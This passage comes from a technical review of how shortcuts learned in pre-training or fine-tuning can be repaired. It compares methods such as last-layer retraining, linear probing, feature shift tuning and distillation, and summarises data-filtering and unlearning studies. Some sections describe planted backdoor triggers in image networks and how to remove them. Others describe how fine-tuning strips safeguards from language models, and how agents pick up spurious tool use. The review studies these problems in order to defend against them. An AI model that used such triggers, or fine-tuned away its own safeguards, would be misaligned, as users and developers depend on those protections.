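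The design may also exaggerate the role of pre-training, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, and the 12 models used LoRA, which restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights. The fully fine-tuned models make LoRA a less likely explanation, but there were only six.

### Shortcuts that fine-tuning introduces

Some habits clearly come from fine-tuning. The language model Tülu 3 tends to add "I hope it is correct" to answers to two-part mathematics problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced this to the fine-tuning data by training models on data with and without the phrase. Models fine-tuned without it never used it, so pre-training was not responsible.

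The case is less clear-cut in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), which tested seven cues that can push a model towards a particular answer, such as a user suggesting one. Pre-trained models almost never followed these cues, but they had a weak internal signal for them, which later training to make the models helpful amplified three- to fivefold. The one exception was a Qwen2.5 model, whose developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter and write some of its pre-training data. Such data may pass on habits from fine-tuning, so it is becoming harder to tell whether a shortcut was inherited from pre-training or introduced by fine-tuning.

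The remedy depends on whether the shortcut came from pre-training or fine-tuning. If it came from fine-tuning, changing the fine-tuning data and starting again from the pre-trained model may be enough. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, also treat shortcuts as a product of fine-tuning and try to remove them from the weight changes it made. Neither approach would help if the pre-trained model already relied on the cue.

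Later training can also add new biases to those from pre-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured a bias rate of 17.8% in a pre-trained model and found that supervised fine-tuning and later stages increased it. The higher rate does not show that every original bias survived, because new ones could have replaced some of them.

### Reinforcement learning

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. During this stage, a counterexample helps only if the model sometimes answers it correctly. If a model follows a shortcut so consistently that it is right only once in 10,000 attempts, 16 attempts at a question have about a 0.16% chance of including a right answer, compared with about 81% if it is right one time in ten.

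*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that an answer's probability in the pre-trained model strongly affects how easily reinforcement learning can teach it. But it also found that models can learn answers they almost never gave if the scoring is accurate and gives enough feedback along the way. Reinforcement learning can therefore replace even a strong habit, although a single score for the final answer may not be enough.

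Developers often score answers with a reward model, a language model trained for that purpose, which can have biases of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different pre-trained models began with different biases, and that training reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. Reinforcement learning can also create new shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to use a tool whenever a certain cue appeared, whether or not they needed it.

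### What is known about the learning rate

None of these studies shows how the learning rate affects an inherited shortcut. Warstadt and colleagues used three rates, but these differed only threefold, and the published results combine them. Itzhak and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, but chose among them mainly by MMLU score and did not report the biases at each rate. Rofin and colleagues compared rates but did not examine shortcuts, and Jain and colleagues used much smaller story-writing models.

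The preference for likely strings would be a good shortcut to test, because it comes from pre-training and counterexamples are easy to make. Researchers could fine-tune copies of a model at several learning rates to reverse lists of words, some with likely answers and some with unlikely ones. Other copies could be trained only on lists with likely answers, which never contradict the shortcut. Testing every copy on new lists would show whether a higher learning rate reduces errors on unlikely answers, and whether it does so without counterexamples.

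## How else can a finished model be repaired?

A higher learning rate changes the weights that support useful features as well as those that support the shortcut. Other repair methods also start from the trained weights, but they change a chosen part of the network, add a term to the loss or undo part of the fine-tuning. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The methods differ most in what the developer has to know about the shortcut.

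### Retraining the last layer

A network may have good features for both the bird and the background but give the background too much weight. The last layer sets these weights, so refitting that layer alone may be enough. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by training a network in the usual way, discarding its last layer and freezing the rest. They then fitted a new last layer on balanced data, which contain many counterexamples to the shortcut because every combination of label and cue is equally common.

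One test used Waterbirds, where the background matches the kind of bird in about 95% of training images, and another used hair colour in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue. The table's average weights each combination by how common it was in training.

| Network | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
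|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Same, last layer refitted | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Trained without the rare groups | 31.9% | 96.0% | 21.7% | 95.2% |
| Same, last layer refitted | 89.9% | 94.3% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

The method needs little data. The smallest of the four groups of held-out Waterbirds pictures had 133 pictures, so a balanced set contained at most 532. Average accuracy fell by about four points in the ordinary networks, partly because the background no longer helped with the common cases.

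The last row is the most surprising. These networks learned their features without any images of waterbirds on land or blond men, yet the features were good enough for a new last layer to classify such images. A simpler test by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy for a network trained without the rare groups rose from 38.4% to about 94%.

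Refitting the last layer fails if the network never learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, in which the cue always matched the core feature during training. The cue was a handwritten digit. When the core feature was a coat or a dress, refitting the last layer gave 90% accuracy on the worst group. When it was a car or a truck, accuracy was only 62%, where guessing would give 50% and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 90%. Letting the digit mismatch the vehicle in 1% of the training pictures raised accuracy after refitting to 81%.

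Pre-training supplied many of the features on Waterbirds, which has only 4,800 training pictures. The method worked much less well there without ImageNet pre-training, but it worked on CelebA with or without it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to repair shortcuts in a standard ImageNet network. Retraining its last layer on pictures with shuffled backgrounds made it rely less on the background. Its reliance on texture was harder to reduce. On pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. A whole network trained on the scrambled pictures classified by shape 81.4% of the time, which means that much of the reliance on texture comes from the earlier layers.

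### Is it the method or the data?

Last-layer retraining became a standard remedy. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls it the state of the art for improving accuracy on rare groups. Some earlier experiments found that it helped even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data, which was hard to explain.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examines why refitting a model's last layer on held-out data helps. Refitting brought large gains when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data, but no improvement over ordinary training when the balance was the same. The researchers had first suspected that training squeezes the features of each class together around the common cases, and that fresh data are not affected, but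 their measurements did not support the idea.

Some variants improve the balance without anyone labelling the cue. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gives to the correct answer and γ is a setting. There is also a correction for class size. Suppose 5% of the examples are counterexamples with p = 0.05 and the rest have p = 0.95. With γ = 4, the counterexamples receive about 66% of the total weight. Token-adaptive loss reweighting, the method for limiting forgetting in language models, does the opposite and favours examples that the model already gets right.

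Hill and colleagues conclude that such variants work mainly by balancing the groups implicitly. This fits the yellow-square experiments, where counterexamples removed a shortcut that cue-free data left in place. Last-layer retraining therefore still needs counterexamples, although it makes good use of a small number of them. A variant that gives a high weight to the network's errors will also give a high weight to mislabelled pictures, because a correct prediction on those counts as an error.

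### Linear probing before fine-tuning

Developers who use a pre-trained network for a new task usually give it a new last layer with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that training the new layer and the older ones together can damage good features, even with an infinitely small learning rate.

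A model with three weights is enough to see why. The input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the output is

f = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is right for the new task, and the correct value of v is 1. The new last layer starts at v = 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the correct output is 1.

Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 1, so the model is also right about inputs with x₂ = 1. If all the weights can change, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1, at v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ never appears in the fine-tuning data. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model then gives 0.786 instead of 1, because the last layer has adapted to features that changed for some inputs but not for others.

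The remedy is to fit the last layer first and then fine-tune everything. The errors are already small when the second stage begins, so the features change very little. In one experiment, the features changed about 20 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues tested the methods on ten pairs of datasets. For example, they fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings.

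| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

They tried several learning rates for each dataset, so a poorly chosen rate probably doesn't explain why full fine-tuning did worse. Even when they used the unfamiliar test data to choose the rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

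These results depend on good pre-trained features. For an older network with worse features, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing on unfamiliar data. Shortcuts are a harder case, because the features may be excellent for most purposes and still include a cue the network should ignore.

In the three-weight model, suppose x₂ is such a cue, so the correct response to it is 0. Linear probing leaves the response at 1, while full fine-tuning happens to reduce it to 0.786. Fitting the last layer first protects what the model learned in pre-training, so it has the same drawback as a small learning rate when the fine-tuning data lack the cue. Lubana and colleagues' experiments with boxes confirm this.

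### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

The method that Lubana and colleagues designed to push a network across a barrier uses two sets of pictures, one with the cue and one without. It adds up three losses:

total = fit + barrier + matching

The fit term is the usual loss on the cue-free pictures, and it teaches the network the right labels.

The barrier term moves the network away from its old solution. At each step, the method picks a random point on the straight line between the old weights and the current ones, and measures the loss L there on pictures with the cue. The term is |1 − L|, so it adds 0.8 to the total loss when L is 0.2 and nothing when L is 1. Without the target of 1, training could keep raising the barrier forever, because this kind of loss has no upper limit.

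A barrier alone does not determine what the network should stop using, so the matching term targets the cue. For each class, it penalises the squared distance between the average features of pictures with the cue and those of pictures without it. If ships with a box and ships without one produce the same average features, the box can contribute little to the prediction. Because the term compares averages, it does not require two versions of the same picture.

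The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the pre-training pictures had boxes. With a random picture behind the box, a network that ignores the box gets about 10% right.

| Method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Random picture, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
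| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After connectivity-based fine-tuning, the box had almost no effect on the network's predictions, and accuracy on pictures without a box was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The results were worse when Lubana and colleagues removed either the barrier term or the matching term.

But the comparison favours connectivity-based fine-tuning. The researchers refitted the last layer on 2,500 pictures without boxes, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues' method calls for balanced data in which the cue appears. Only connectivity-based fine-tuning had access to pictures with boxes. A fairer baseline would be ordinary fine-tuning on counterexamples, which a developer could easily make by moving the boxes.

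The method did less well on CIFAR-100. With boxes on 60% of the pre-training pictures, the repaired network scored 42.7% on pictures without a box and 36.4% on pictures with a random box, where its answer matched the box 14.6% of the time. With boxes on 90%, this match rate rose to 46.0%. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning had a match rate of 19.6%, but also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

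All these cues were artificial, and the developer knew which pictures contained them. A natural background is harder to separate because every photograph has one.

### When the cue is unknown

Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, tried to repair inherited shortcuts without knowing the cues behind them or having the pre-training data. In one example, a network pre-trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned to recognise bird species. It identified a bird correctly when they blurred everything except the head and tail, but incorrectly when they also revealed a bird feeder. A network trained from scratch was right both times. Yang and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained network had learned to associate the feeder with another kind of bird.

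Their method, Concept-Tuning, divides each picture's features into patches. One part of the loss makes matching patches, such as the necks of two birds of the same species, more alike. This strengthens details that pre-training had neglected. Another part borrows a formula from causal inference, front-door adjustment:

P(answer) = Σ_z P(z | picture) × Σ_f P(f) × P(answer | f, z)

Here z is a patch and f is a full set of features. The inner sum averages the prediction over the features found across the whole dataset, not just those that appear with the patch in this picture. A feeder in the picture should then have less influence on what the network predicts from the head.

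Concept-Tuning improved accuracy by up to 4.76% over earlier fine-tuning methods. However, the network only approximates the formula, so some of the inherited association can remain. An accuracy gain is also weaker evidence than a counterfactual test, because it could come from better neck and tail features while the model still responds to feeders as before.

### Choosing which layers to train

If a shortcut occupied a particular part of the network, a developer could retrain that part and leave the rest unchanged. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one block of layers at a time and kept the version that did best on held-out data from the new setting.

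The best block to tune depended on what had changed. For blurred or noisy pictures, it was the first block, which processes the raw image. For Waterbirds and CelebA, it was the last layer, which is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings. On balanced data, tuning the best block scored 89.9% on Waterbirds and 86.2% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 82.2% for tuning everything. The difference on Waterbirds is small relative to the variation between runs.

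Trying every block of a ResNet-50 takes five fine-tuning runs, counting the last layer as a block. Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper rule that sets a separate learning rate for each group of weights, in proportion to

size of the gradient / size of the weights

One method sets higher learning rates for weights whose gradients on the new data are large relative to the weights themselves. It needs only one training run. It often helped with other kinds of changes in the data, but on Waterbirds and CelebA it gave the same average scores as tuning all weights at a single rate.

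More recent work suggests that a shortcut may not have a single location. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image networks, one on biased data, in which the cue nearly always matched the label, and the other on balanced data, in which the cue was uninformative. They divided each network into six blocks and built hybrids, with some blocks learned from the biased data and the rest from the balanced data. They then measured how many of the extra errors caused by the shortcut remained. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut.

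Two of these hybrids help explain when last-layer retraining works:

| Earlier blocks learned from | Last layer learned from | Share of the extra errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data | Balanced data | About 12% to 33% |
| Balanced data | Biased data | Under 1% on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, up to 17.5% on CelebA |

Training the last layer on balanced data removes most, but not all, of the errors, even when the features come from biased data. In the other hybrid, a last layer trained on biased data learned almost no shortcut when the features came from balanced data, so the earlier blocks largely determine whether a shortcut is easy to learn. Last-layer retraining does not change those blocks, so a network repaired this way may quickly relearn the shortcut if later training data favour the cue again. The hybrids do not test this directly.

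The blocks that contributed most to encoding the shortcut also varied. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks contributed about 80% of the encoding of a watermark in CIFAR-10 pictures. On CelebA, the fifth block contributed 59% of the encoding of a person's sex. Tsoy and Konstantinov then raised or lowered the learning rate in selected blocks by a factor of three. They could partly predict from their measurements which changes would reduce the shortcut, but they conclude that such repairs have to be tailored to both the dataset and the network.

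### Feature shift tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove planted triggers that had appeared in 1% or less of the training pictures, so Min and colleagues designed a method for these cases. They reasoned that as long as the old last layer still maps certain features to the attacker's class, fine-tuning on clean pictures will do little to change those features.

Feature shift tuning replaces the last layer with random weights, then trains the whole network on a small set of clean pictures with the loss

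ordinary loss + α × (w · w_old)

where w is the new last layer, w_old is the old one and α is a setting. The product w · w_old is large when the two point in the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. The penalty therefore pushes the new layer away from the old one. After each step, the method rescales w to the length of w_old, because otherwise training could keep lowering the penalty just by making w longer.

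Min and colleagues tried two simpler designs before this one. The table shows averages over four kinds of trigger, each added to 1% or 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| New last layer, then train everything | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| New last layer kept random, train the rest | 15.1% | 91.8% |
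| Feature shift tuning | 0.4% | 93.3% |

This took ten epochs on 2% as many pictures as the original training, and the method still worked well with only 50 pictures. It also removed a trigger designed to blend in with ordinary features, cutting its success rate from 83.0% to 1.4%. Accuracy fell more on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, from 85.2% to 79.7%.

The learning rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.01, a tenth of the initial rate used to train most of these networks. Small steps on data without the trigger were therefore enough to repair the network once the loss pushed it away from its old solution. The cyclic schedules that Sha and colleagues used against triggers needed much higher rates.

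The method may work on natural shortcuts if the fine-tuning pictures lack the cue. With a new last layer, the network must reconnect its features to the labels, and it can only use features that appear in those pictures. But if snow still accompanies every ptarmigan, the network can reconnect snow to the label. Min and colleagues tested only planted triggers. A network that never learned to recognise the bird would also have much more to learn from a small set of pictures.

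### Trimming the change made by fine-tuning

If a shortcut entered during fine-tuning, the model's weights from before fine-tuning are a useful reference. Sun and Troitskii subtract each table of old weights from the new one, which leaves the change:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

They break this change down with a singular value decomposition, which expresses any table as a sum of simple patterns in order of size. They then add only the largest patterns back to the old weights, without further training.

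They tried this on three language models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, each fine-tuned on four classification tasks. In one task, the models had to recognise toxic comments, with mentions of groups such as religions as the cue. They measured the shortcut by the gap in accuracy between common and rare groups. Keeping 5% to 20% of the patterns narrowed this gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. In the paper's summary, they claim a reduction of up to five times, but 68% is only about threefold.

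Keeping the smallest patterns or a random selection worked less well, so it matters which patterns are kept. LoRA, which limits the number of patterns from the start, did not reduce the gap in the same way. Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning puts the main task in the largest patterns and weaker correlations in the smaller ones. They inferred this from the effect of removing patterns and did not examine what each pattern does. Some of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its original weights.

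In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on film reviews in which every negative review carried a marker and no positive review did. The model's accuracy on balanced test data was about 51%, barely better than guessing. As the researchers removed more of the fine-tuning update, accuracy rose towards the original model's 87%. No part of the update was worth keeping, so the only repair was to undo it.

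The method does not remove shortcuts learned during pre-training. If fine-tuning had partly corrected such a shortcut through many small changes, trimming those changes could bring the shortcut back. The procedure uses no labels for the cue, but the reported results come from the best setting for each model and task, and finding that setting required a test set with known groups.

### What each method needs

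In the table, "cue labels" means knowing which examples contain which cue, and "original data" means examples from the training that produced the shortcut, or others with the same cue.

| Method | Cue labels | Balanced data | Original data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Usually, to balance the data | Yes, or reweighted data | No | Very low |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | No | No | No | About one fine-tuning run |
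| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes | One run with extra loss calculations |
| Concept-Tuning | No | No | No | One run with extra layers and losses |
| Tuning the best block | Yes | Yes | No | One run per block |
| Feature shift tuning | No, but the data must be free of the cue | No | No | 10 to 15 epochs on a small set |
| Trimming the weight change | Only to choose how much to keep | Only for that choice | No, but the earlier weights | No training |

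## When is it better to change pre-training or start again?

All of these repairs start with a network that already has the shortcut. A developer who controls pre-training can instead try to stop the network from learning it, or can discard some or all of the old weights and train again. The main argument for these options is that repairing a network that learned the wrong rule first may take as much work as training a new one. The arguments against them are that they are expensive, that it is hard to know which shortcuts to prevent, and that there is evidence that fine-tuning data can put a bias back.

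### Preventing a shortcut with cue-free data

In the two-weight model, training on cue-free data leaves the cue weight at its starting value. That value might be 0.5 after pre-training, but it is close to zero in a new network. Training a new network on cue-free data can therefore prevent a shortcut that fine-tuning on the same data cannot remove.

When Lubana and colleagues trained a network from scratch on pictures without boxes, it barely responded to boxes. But it was much less accurate than the fine-tuned networks, because starting again also gave up everything useful from pre-training.

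Changing the pre-training data avoids that loss. After fine-tuning on balanced data, Salman and colleagues' age classifier was still more sensitive to sex than a network whose pre-training data had also been balanced.

### When a head start saves no time

Starting from old weights can hurt accuracy even when the old data is sound. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a dataset, then continued on the whole dataset. They compared these warm starts with networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. The table shows accuracy on held-out pictures.

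| Model, dataset and optimizer | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

A warm start did little harm to logistic regression, which fits the theory that linear classifiers like it reach much the same solution wherever they start. The deep networks did worse after a warm start, even when they had trained on the first half of the data for only a few epochs.

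These runs used a learning rate of 0.001. Ash and Adams then tried rates up to 0.1 and several batch sizes. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, even excluding the time spent on the first half. Their final weights also had little relation to their starting weights. These networks had apparently matched the fresh ones by forgetting what they had learned, much as Lubana and colleagues describe for fine-tuning at large rates.

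This is the best evidence that repairing a model can take as much training as starting from scratch, but it concerns general accuracy, not shortcuts. It also applies mainly when the new dataset is large. When Ash and Adams pre-trained a model on one dataset and then trained it on a small sample of another, the pre-training often helped. With larger samples, training from scratch often gave better results.

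### Critical learning periods

Data from early in training can affect a network more than later data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto blurred CIFAR-10 pictures early in training by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again. They then trained for 160 more epochs on sharp pictures. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp pictures.

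Other kinds of bad data, such as upside-down pictures or shuffled labels, did no lasting harm, and networks recovered from them quickly. Even pure noise did less damage than blur, perhaps because blurred pictures trained the network to ignore fine detail.

By analogy, a shortcut may be hardest to repair when it stopped the network from learning the low-level features it needs. A network that learned both plumage and snow can shift its reliance from snow to plumage, but one that never learned plumage because snow worked so well is more like the network trained only on blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues did not test shortcuts, so this is an inference.

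*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in models much simpler than modern networks, with stronger effects in deeper models, so these periods do not depend on the details of modern networks. But their effects may not be permanent. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the blur experiment and reports that changes such as a cyclic learning rate can almost entirely prevent the loss of adaptability. A developer with a damaged network therefore has reason to try a higher learning rate before starting again.

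### Changing the pre-training objective

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) directly compared correcting a model during pre-training with correcting it afterwards in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They wanted language models to avoid producing offensive text, personal information and badly formatted code. These unwanted behaviours are not strictly shortcuts, but the question of when to correct them is the same.

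Their most successful method, conditional training, keeps the unwanted text but labels it. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code, and a "good" or "bad" marker goes in front of it. The model learns from both kinds, and users then put the "good" marker at the start of their prompts. In models with 124 million weights, trained on 3.3 billion tokens, this cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering out the worst documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks.

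To test late correction, they pre-trained models without the scores for the first 50% or 90% of training, then used the scores for the rest. The table shows how much personal information the models produced, in detected items per character.

| When training used the scores | Tokens with scores | Personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 3.3 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
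| Last tenth | About 300 million | 0.0023 |

Korbak and colleagues describe early correction as two to three times more effective here, although these scores differ by factors of only 1.4 and 1.8. The difference was larger when another model searched for prompts that would extract personal information. The model corrected throughout pre-training needed ten rounds of this to perform as badly as a model corrected late did after one.

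Each fine-tuning method had its own search for a good learning rate, so overly small steps probably don't explain the gap. The amount of correction might explain it, because the models corrected throughout also saw two to eleven times as many scored tokens. Separating the effect of timing from the effect of amount would require giving both kinds of model the same number of scored tokens, early for some and late for others.

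Changing the pre-training objective can also make a shortcut harder to remove. For example, sharpness-aware pre-training would probably protect shortcuts along with useful abilities.

### Filtering the pre-training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effects of filtering pre-training data last. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, using filters that aimed to leave out knowledge related to biological weapons. The strong filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A weaker version used a classifier in the final phase of pre-training to restore harmless documents that the list had excluded.

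| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, no options shown | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The biology test itself had a shortcut. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 items that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question.

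They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of text and a learning rate one-fifteenth of the pre-training peak. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pre-training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. One that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated to biology. The same kind of fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models.

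Filtering may work less well for shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has given much less reliable protection in other studies. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. A shortcut is usually closer to a tendency. For example, nearly all text teaches a language model to prefer likely strings of words, so removing a handful of documents would not prevent it from learning that preference.

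For such a cue, a developer would have to break the correlation throughout the data instead of removing a topic. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) argues that correlations from pre-training carry over into a model's later predictions, but its method is meant to correct them after pre-training. A more direct test would pre-train two models on the same text, except that the correlation is broken for one of them, then fine-tune both identically and compare how much they rely on the cue.

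### Partial restarts

Developers don't have to choose between keeping all the old weights and discarding them all. Ash and Adams propose a compromise called shrink and perturb, which changes every weight before training on the new data:

starting weight = λ × old weight + small random noise

With λ = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.3 plus noise. In experiments that kept adding new CIFAR-10 pictures, models trained with this setting were as accurate as models trained from scratch, and they trained much faster.

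Shrinking a network's weights makes it less confident without changing its answers much. In a simple four-layer network, multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. If one of two classes led by 10 points, it now leads by 1.3, so the network's confidence falls from 99.995% to about 79%, but its answer stays the same. Familiar examples then produce useful gradients again, so new examples no longer dominate training.

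Shrinking alone does not remove a shortcut, because the answers stay the same. Suppose both weights in the two-weight model start at 0.5 and shrink to 0.3. Retraining on data without the cue then raises the core weight to 1 and leaves the cue weight at 0.3. Five rounds of shrinking and retraining on such data would reduce the cue weight to 0.04. But if the cue still matches the label, retraining raises both weights back to 0.5, and the shortcut returns in full. Ash and Adams did not test the method on shortcuts.

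Restarting only part of the network may not be enough. Shrinking just the last layer did not close the gap in Ash and Adams's experiments. Min and colleagues' feature shift tuning also replaces only the last layer, but then retrains the whole network.

### Distilling into a new network

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student starts with fresh weights but can keep some of the teacher's abilities.

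*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why the starting weights matter. The researchers trained one language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model, and a new model with random weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. All three models ended up behaving almost identically, but when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster. The new model learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. This held at every learning rate they tried.

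A perfect teacher is rarely available, so the researchers also used standard unlearning methods to suppress an ability in a model, then distilled that model into a new student. The student relearned the ability much more slowly than its teacher did.

To save computing time, they tried a partial restart. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 40% of each old weight, plus a little noise. Distillation then restores the wanted abilities. A larger α generally made the suppressed ability harder to relearn but required more training. At the method's strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed.

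The method worked less well on Gemma 2, an existing model with two billion weights. It made suppressed knowledge harder to relearn but lowered general-knowledge scores by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pre-training did.

Although distillation doesn't pass on abilities that the teacher no longer shows, it can still pass on a shortcut that the teacher uses. If the teacher calls a ptarmigan in grass a prairie-chicken, a student that copies its answers will probably learn the same mistake. The developer therefore has to correct the teacher's behaviour before distilling.

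*Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) instead trains the student to match the teacher's explanations, which estimate how much each part of the picture contributed to the teacher's answer. If the background doesn't affect the teacher's answer, it shouldn't affect the student's either, provided that the explanations are accurate.

A student model may learn a shortcut even from a good teacher if the distillation data contain a cue. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) added artificial cues to the training pictures. Students trained with simple distillation methods did little better than guessing on the test pictures, while a method that also aligned the student's internal strategy with the teacher's continued to work well. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) also warns that students may pick up easy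 cues from the data, and proposes pushing them away from features that the teacher relied on early in its own training but relied on less later.

### When changing pre-training does little

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, present the main evidence against acting before fine-tuning. They reduced RoBERTa's social biases with a standard method, added noise to its word representations, or replaced all its weights with random ones. They then fine-tuned the model to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments.

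None of this changed the final biases much. In the biographies task, the model was 1.3 times as likely to correctly classify a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she", however strongly they applied the bias-reduction method. A model with no pre-training was less accurate (80.4% compared with 86.3%) but had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93, so the fine-tuning biographies were evidently enough to teach the bias.

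But changing the fine-tuning data did not always help either. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation had little effect, in contrast to Wang and Russakovsky's success with images. The balanced biographies still contained other words associated with men or women.

The toxicity task gives the clearest support for starting again. RoBERTa tended to label harmless comments as toxic if they mentioned certain groups, such as gay people. Steed and colleagues removed every mention of these groups from the fine-tuning data. The pre-trained model kept almost the same biases, with a correlation of 0.93 between those before and after the removal. Without pre-training, the correlation was only 0.09. However, leaving even a few mentions in the data restored the bias, and skipping pre-training lowered accuracy on the original data from 94.3% to 67.4%.

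Reducing bias before fine-tuning may have a longer-lasting effect if it is done through training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tunes a model with a loss that penalises bias, then replaces its last layer and fine-tunes it on another task without that penalty. It reports that some of the reduction in bias can carry over to the new task.

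All these methods also require knowing what to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues could start from 24,453 papers that experts had already identified as relevant, part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to create. Nobody has such a list for shortcuts. The standard ImageNet network learned its response to chain-like patterns from ordinary photographs. Removing one easy cue may also lead a network to use the next easiest one.

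### What retraining costs

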